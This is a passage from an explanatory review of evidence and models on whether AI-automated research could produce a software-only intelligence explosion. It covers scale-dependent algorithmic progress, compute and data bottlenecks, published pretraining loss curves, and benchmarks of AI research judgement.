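| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these improvements give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought just a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have brought in the same time.

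The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If a company trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, increasing only the compute, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

These numbers rest on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 scale. Far fewer people have tuned large LSTMs than large transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might have kept pace with the transformer up to a larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent improvements still supplied most of the gain, but this doesn't rule out a change of slope at larger scales. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues earlier estimated from published models that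 the transformer brought only a 7.2-fold efficiency gain (range 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of all algorithmic progress.

The study also stops in 2023. A critic's forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists techniques from DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as predicting several tokens at once, compressing the model's working memory and using a newer optimiser called Muon. The study is therefore incomplete, but the list doesn't show that the missing techniques work equally well at every scale, and some may also be scale-dependent.

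### What this means for a fixed stock of chips

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains how scale dependence can inflate estimates of *r*. Suppose researchers invent a technique that gives a 1.1x gain at the current scale. Their company then buys more chips, and by the time anyone measures the technique, it gives a 4x gain. Attributing the whole 4x gain to research inflates *r*, because most of it came from the extra chips. In a software-only singularity, the company wouldn't have those chips, and the gain would stay at 1.1x.

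Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with the previous year's rather than one from a decade ago. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it records a gain of 3.3 times. To measure progress on a fixed stock of chips, it should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, a gain of only 2.5 times.

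Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter. That may be small next to the other uncertainties, but it would take an *r* of 1.2 down to about 0.9, below the threshold. But Davidson and Houlden's simulation had already cut *r* from 3 to 1.7 for much the same reason, and if the true correction is only a quarter, that cut was too large. Companies could settle the question by publishing the comparison at the old scale, as Davidson asks them to do.

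Estimates based on long historical records have a bigger problem, since the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. Ho points out that many of these estimates also assumed only a threefold annual gain in efficiency. Assuming a tenfold gain instead would roughly double the growth rate, and therefore *r*, if nothing else changed. Ho weighs this against scale dependence and now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, though still possible. Ho gives about a 15% chance to software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in one year.

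A company's stock of chips could be fixed but already very large. If automated researchers found a design that improved on the transformer's scaling as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, their company could immediately use it in a full-sized training run and get most of the benefit without waiting for new chips. Developers in 2017 had to wait years for theirs. But Gundlach and colleagues identified only two large scale-dependent improvements in a decade, so this argument depends on AI finding the next one much faster than people have. The automated researchers would also have to recognise such a design from small experiments, where it may look unremarkable.

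Recent models provide some evidence that progress doesn't always need larger training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 was more advanced. Scaling up a fixed set of algorithms can't explain that improvement. However, OpenAI achieved it by greatly expanding post-training, which had been a small part of total training compute, so it was still adding compute to the stage that mattered most. Once post-training takes up a large share of the compute budget, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't expand it that much again.

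### Better data or better algorithms

Much of this improvement may come from data, although researchers often call all of it algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

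At the largest scale, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so new data helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were using far more of the web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

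Together, the gains amount to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. This is well below most estimates for leading models, as one would expect if larger training runs benefit more from the same improvements.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design hardly matters. Much of that research made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that tests on small models don't measure. Small models also gain more from carefully chosen data because they have little capacity to spare, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from it.

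Some of the apparent gain from data comes from how compute is counted. A developer can train a small model on text generated by a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Ho notes that such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also doesn't help a company build a model better than the best one it already has, which is what the feedback loop requires.

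A large role for data has mixed implications for the software-only hypothesis. Gains from data may depend less on ever larger training runs, and automated researchers could test many ways of filtering text by trial and error. Ryan Greenblatt has made this point about past improvements in data. Ho suggests that better practice problems for reinforcement learning might be enough to drive an explosion. But the benefits of better data may also depend on scale, a question that Gundlach and colleagues describe as an active area of research.

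### The companies' own records

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code kept out of training, a kind of internal measurement that outside researchers had lacked. The post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that companies should track pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

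METR staff fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Extra compute normally reduces loss by less and less, so a steady increase in compute would have made the decline slow down.

The timing fits a feedback loop in which AI had started to speed up its own development, but also a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, known as Spud, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research all at once and then used computing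 capacity it already had. The long plateau before 2026 supports this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The loss record doesn't show which of these accounts is right because it plots loss against time, not compute. Calculating efficiency gains from the fall in loss would require knowing how much compute each model took to train. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs all lower the loss, and a model trained on more code will predict code better even if nothing else has changed. The test sample is also small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can affect the scores. Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the sudden bend is partly a product of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

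Comparing models with equal pretraining loss helps separate gains made in pretraining from those made later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a range from 35% to 75%. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't capture a large part of recent progress.

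Loss fell sharply in 2026, but broad measures of capability show no corresponding improvement. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that the gap arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss reduction is weak evidence for a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

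Anthropic released a loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both, so pretraining has improved at both companies. But both curves plot loss against time, so neither is enough on its own to tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from larger training runs.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is more cautious about Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.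 Lorica notes that they could also use the wait to find better ways to train. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the pattern in open models also holds for the leading companies, which is far from certain.

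## Whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the loop

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas. Nobody can reliably predict whether a change to a training algorithm will improve a large model, so researchers train smaller models with and without the change and compare the results. Every test needs chips, so if a company with a fixed stock of chips had a million AI researchers, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments, and the feedback loop would slow down however clever they were.

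AI companies already spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $5 billion and the share that went to final training runs at 9.6%. Epoch AI estimated that share by adding up the likely training costs of the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and final runs took 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

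The other 90% at OpenAI paid for synthetic training data and models the company never released, as well as experiments. These figures measure spending, and research jobs leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Heavy spending on compute for experiments doesn't prove that compute is irreplaceable either. A company may run so many experiments because chips are cheap compared with researchers. If it had unlimited researchers, it might run fewer, better experiments.

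### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it combines experimental compute *K* and research labour *L* into research effort *E*, the same *E* as in the equation for software progress:

E = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour today. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If *K* and *L* both equal 1 today, *E* also equals 1, and a later *E* of 5 means five times as much effective research.

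Many economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, which means ρ is negative, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how fast software would progress if compute stayed at 1 while labour grew without limit. With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, the formula becomes (0.5 + 0.5·L^(−0.2))^(−5). As *L* grows, the term containing it shrinks towards zero, leaving 0.5^(−5), or 32. With these values, software progress could be at most 32 times as fast as today, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers.

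With equal weights, the general ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ), and it moves a great deal with small changes in ρ:

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as much labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With ρ at −0.2, a weight of two thirds, which Ho and Whitfill use, lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8, while a weight of 0.4 raises it to about 98.

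A ceiling also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas keep getting harder to find after progress has reached its maximum speed. Whitfill and Wu derive three cases, which translate into the exponents λ and β as follows:

- If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when λ is larger than β, which is the usual condition that *r* is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the loop accelerates when λ multiplied by labour's share is larger than β. This is the correction that cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates to a third.
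- If σ is below 1, the loop keeps accelerating only if β is negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. So if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, the loop eventually stops, though it could produce a lot of progress first.

### The case for a bottleneck

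Erdil and Barnett made this argument for Epoch AI in 2025. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy, where inputs are often poor substitutes for each other. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that a software-only singularity would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson isn't sure how they got from σ to that conclusion, but a ρ of −0.4 implies a ceiling of about six, which would leave little room for an explosion. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100.

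Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the survey of five researchers, also found that compute for experiments was a likely bottleneck. The researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up from 900 times as much labour. With equal weights, the formula gives the same speed-up when ρ is about −0.2.

### Opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee if labour and compute replace each other easily, but the ratio should have changed little if the two must be used together.

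When Whitfill and Wu measured the compute input as raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. In the theory, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

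Both results come from the same rise in compute per employee. In the raw-compute model, companies were switching to compute because it had become cheap. In the frontier-experiments model, they had to buy more compute to keep testing ideas at a relevant size, because their training runs were growing. The cost of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with training runs. Suppose a company's largest run becomes ten times as big. If its researchers can still learn what they need from experiments of the old size, they can run as many as before with the same compute. If the experiments must also become ten times as big, the same compute is enough for only a tenth as many. In a software-only singularity, the stock of chips would also limit the size of training runs, so the number of near-frontier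 experiments would stay roughly constant while the number of researchers grew rapidly.

The data are too limited to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year suggest that research spending was closer to nine times training spending, though the two sources may define research differently. An error of a constant factor in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would. The assumption also holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong.

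They report similar results from several checks. When they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they estimated 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for frontier experiments. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. With equal weights, that estimate would cap speed at about 300 times today's, so even the more optimistic model doesn't rule out an eventual bottleneck.

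### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. These are good reasons to distrust a ρ of −0.4, but eight guesses can't establish a better number.

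Over longer periods, economists find values of ρ closer to 0, perhaps because businesses reorganise to use more of whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days. However, reorganising a factory often means buying different machines, which a company with a fixed stock of chips can't do.

Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Abundant labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code, so Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling. Davidson argues that the exact value within the range from −0.2 to 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold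 difference when labour has grown only 1,000-fold.

Another objection applies the formula to a company with today's chips but only one researcher. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, the formula implies that no amount of hiring could make progress more than six times as fast. Real companies with thousands of researchers surely exceed that limit by a wide margin. But equal weights make sense only when both inputs are valuable at the margin. The lone researcher couldn't use most of the chips, so labour would deserve nearly all the weight. Today's companies pay heavily for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is close to worthless. If the formula starts from these companies, cutting their workforce to a thousandth slows progress about 200-fold, which is not absurd.

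The history of spending is harder to dismiss. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-millionfold, while research labour has grown perhaps a few thousandfold. If σ were well below 1, compute would by now be so plentiful that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on it. That share has not shrunk, which is essentially why Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate of σ is so high. The argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

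#### Smaller experiments

Researchers may not need experiments close to the size of a frontier training run. A company that spends nine times as much on experiments as on its final training run could afford nine full-sized tests, 900 tests at 1% of full size or 9,000 at 0.1%. But to keep pace with a workforce that keeps doubling, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu show that the ability to extrapolate from small tests doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion if that ability stays fixed.

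There is also some evidence that small tests miss important discoveries. Josephson concludes from the research literature that developing and validating the biggest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute. Researchers limited to small tests would be most likely to overlook improvements that depend on scale.

Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But the leading companies might still have run enough of them, even if the worldwide number fell. The research workforce also grew over those years, and larger training runs increased the measured gains, so a shortage of experiments could have held progress back without visibly slowing it.

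#### Cheaper experiments

More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much compute, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. Suppose the same improvement also doubles the number of automated researchers. Both inputs in the formula then double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ. The loop would accelerate whenever *r* is above 1, even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all.

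The weak point is the phrase "of a given capability". A company that becomes more efficient will usually train a better model with the same compute, so an experiment that uses 1% of that compute needs as much as before. Whitfill and Wu likewise note that better algorithms don't change the number of frontier experiments a company can run. A company could instead first reduce the compute needed to run existing models, then use the larger AI workforce to develop new capabilities. Whether that would succeed depends on how much researchers can learn from models that are no longer at the frontier.

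Ryan Greenblatt gives an extreme example of labour replacing compute. With enough AI researchers, a company could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and would need no chips for experiments. Davidson presents this only as a sign that the formula fails in the limit. In practice, this would save no compute, because the AI researchers run on chips and would use many operations for each calculation.

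### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2025, Davidson estimated an overall 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives a similar figure. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Erdil and Kokotajlo about a feedback loop on fixed compute that continues for many orders of magnitude and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave such a loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because Erdil's includes a deadline.

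Erdil's stated reason is that the evidence is too weak to support a high probability. This is a more modest claim than saying that a shortage of compute would stop the loop. Erdil's general expectations about AI have also changed. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had run Epoch AI together, expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

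### How well AI chooses experiments

Researchers who choose better experiments need fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability by comparing AI models with human experts on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. They kept the tasks private so that no model could have seen the answers.

The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but doesn't write code. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments, so a model can't gain an advantage by programming better. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total. The researchers recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

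The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2, which has the same effect as a chip that runs experiments twice as fast.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. If the faster trend continued for a year, better choices of experiment would be worth a 16-fold increase in experimental compute.

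The quality of the models' final results has grown much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because late in a research project, a lot of extra compute may bring only a small improvement, so a model that does slightly better can appear to save a great deal of compute.

Two of the additional tests are relevant to whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became about 1.4 times as compute-efficient, at 53% higher total cost, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the test. The best models had closed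 about half the gap between the error of a simple guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

TasteVal's tasks are easier than research at a leading company in ways that probably favour AI. Every task has a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. Unlike the strongest human experts, the models also rarely repeated an experiment to check for random variation. However, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could afford to give the model much more time to think.

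None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new component. Most combined or adjusted known methods. The human solutions contained no new components either, so this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than the experts. But it leaves open whether the trend would continue once known methods run out.

The benchmark also gives every participant a problem to solve, whereas a company must decide which problems are worth the compute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

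Jaffe and Sherburn estimate what their trend would mean for two models of AI progress, assuming it continues and applies at leading companies. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI Futures Model, the chance that better research judgement alone causes accelerating progress rises from 51% to 88%.

The other model is by Cunningham and colleagues, who measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, and put the current effect at about 9%. They did not include gains from choosing better experiments, which would make the loop self-sustaining for most plausible values of the other inputs, but only if AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself once experiments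 took more than about 30% of the budget. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending, so the loop would probably not sustain itself at a company with today's mix of spending.

A high multiplier on one chip also can't show whether findings from small experiments hold for the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this point.

### Experiments on the research process

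Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets, which would separate the effect of compute from that of talent. Company records can't do this, because the best researchers tend to work where there are the most chips. Ho and Whitfill also want to test how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data.

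Patel and Han have begun to address the question about data with a study close to the kind Ho and Whitfill had in mind. It used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing, according to Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The study attributed more of the progress to data than to model design, a result that Ho and Whitfill had suggested could make an explosion less likely. Patel draws the opposite conclusion, because most of the improvement came from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

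Testing how improvements scale is much more expensive. Finding out whether a technique works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Gundlach and colleagues studied the same question by comparing old and new designs, but their models were far smaller.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate σ, but no results from a trial with random compute budgets appear to be public as of December 2026. TasteVal doesn't provide this evidence because every participant had the same 40 hours of computing and could plan accordingly. But its tasks would suit such a trial. Randomly giving some experts 10 hours and others 40 would show how much careful thought can make up for missing compute, at least for research that fits on a single chip.

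## Tasks, data and training time that could hold research back

AI research involves many tasks, and AI systems will probably learn to do some of them long before others. A company might hand over all its programming to AI while people still decide which projects get the most chips. If building a better model requires all of these tasks, the ones that only people can do will eventually limit how fast research moves.

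Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a simple estimate of this limit. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science. If AI does a share *f* of the work *S* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times as fast. Speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold makes the project only about 1.65 times as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before.

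The law assumes that the mix of work never changes, which Duraisamy concedes is simplistic. A company with cheap AI labour could switch to methods that need less human input. How much this helps depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The economist Benjamin Jones similarly finds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

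### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a feedback loop in which people always keep some share of the research tasks, whereas Eth and Davidson start from full automation. Progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough.

In this model, AI progress helps research by improving AI's capability and efficiency. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, and doing a task better also counts as efficiency. The number of human researchers, *L*, and the stock of chips are fixed. The chips supply AI labour equal to *X* researchers, so *X* grows only when efficiency improves.

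The company divides its people and AI labour among the tasks to get as much research as possible. Two limits apply:

research capacity ≤ L + X

research capacity ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first limit is the total supply of labour. The second is the most research that *L* people could do with unlimited AI labour, since they would still have to do the tasks AI can't. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The table gives the second limit as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

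| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ is 0 | Limit if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0, no task can make up for another, and the limits match Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which makes the last few human tasks much less of an obstacle. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, so Tadepalli takes the number from Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy.

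Efficiency gains alone can't sustain acceleration. If AI can still do only half the tasks, a company can never do more than six times as much research, however many times it doubles its AI labour. New ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

Capability gains alone would not produce a software-only singularity. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more would never have more than 10,000 researchers' worth of labour, however many tasks its AI learned. Each newly automated task would draw AI labour away from the others, and research problems would keep getting harder while the workforce stayed the same size. Better efficiency would add AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones.

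Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, much like *r*. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the human limit doubles. Acceleration lasts only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one eventually determines how strong the acceleration is.

### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli calculates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. The central estimates are that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

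Nobody can directly observe the share of research tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli estimates how fast it grows from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The calculation combines three findings:

- The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
- About 46% of its growth came from better software, and the rest from more training compute.
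- Each doubling brings about 60% of the remaining hours of work within AI's reach, judging by how METR's tasks vary in length.

Together, these imply that software alone cuts the share of work only people can do by more than two thirds each year. After adjusting for σ and staff growth, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges around the central values.

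| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The capability condition alone held in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% figure depends on input ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and a different but equally reasonable choice would give a different percentage. It also assumes that the model is correct. For both reasons, it is not the probability of a software-only singularity. Nor does it independently confirm the earlier argument for even odds, because both come from comparing similar estimates of efficiency growth with the growth of research inputs.

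Tadepalli puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would.

The estimate of that rate is fragile. Half its weight comes from the falling cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. That source alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4. A sixth of the weight comes from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for improvements that work at any scale, which alone would give about 0.1. Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more to train it,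 so some of the measured gain may not be available on a fixed stock of chips.

The evidence for high capability returns is also limited. Only 15 of the METR tasks in the calculation took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. Fitting the pattern to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Ord adds that a model could reach an infinite time horizon just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task METR uses, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

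Tadepalli's model leaves out training compute and experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the loop. This may make acceleration look easier than it is. The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only more efficient. Such judgement might open up research that no number of ordinary researchers could do, which would make acceleration easier than in the model. The model doesn't cover what would happen if AI took over the last human tasks.

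### Where the data would come from

Data could hold research back even if AI could do every task. Developers have relied heavily on internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 people will probably not write new text fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People can also write demonstrations for a model to copy, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for a system that outperforms them.

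Developers can get around this shortage in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A model can attempt thousands of problems, and its developer can train it on the attempts that pass an automatic check. Companies also build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or puzzles that score the model's actions. Much of AI research suits this approach because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result improved.

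In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that a software-only loop doesn't need ever more data. Better software means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same text in any number of experiments. Data quality is a more serious concern, because much past progress may have come from better data.

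Past improvements in training data mostly brought it closer to the best that people can produce. Developers filtered out bad text, paid experts for worked examples and built training environments from existing software. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples from scratch, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the result. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible.

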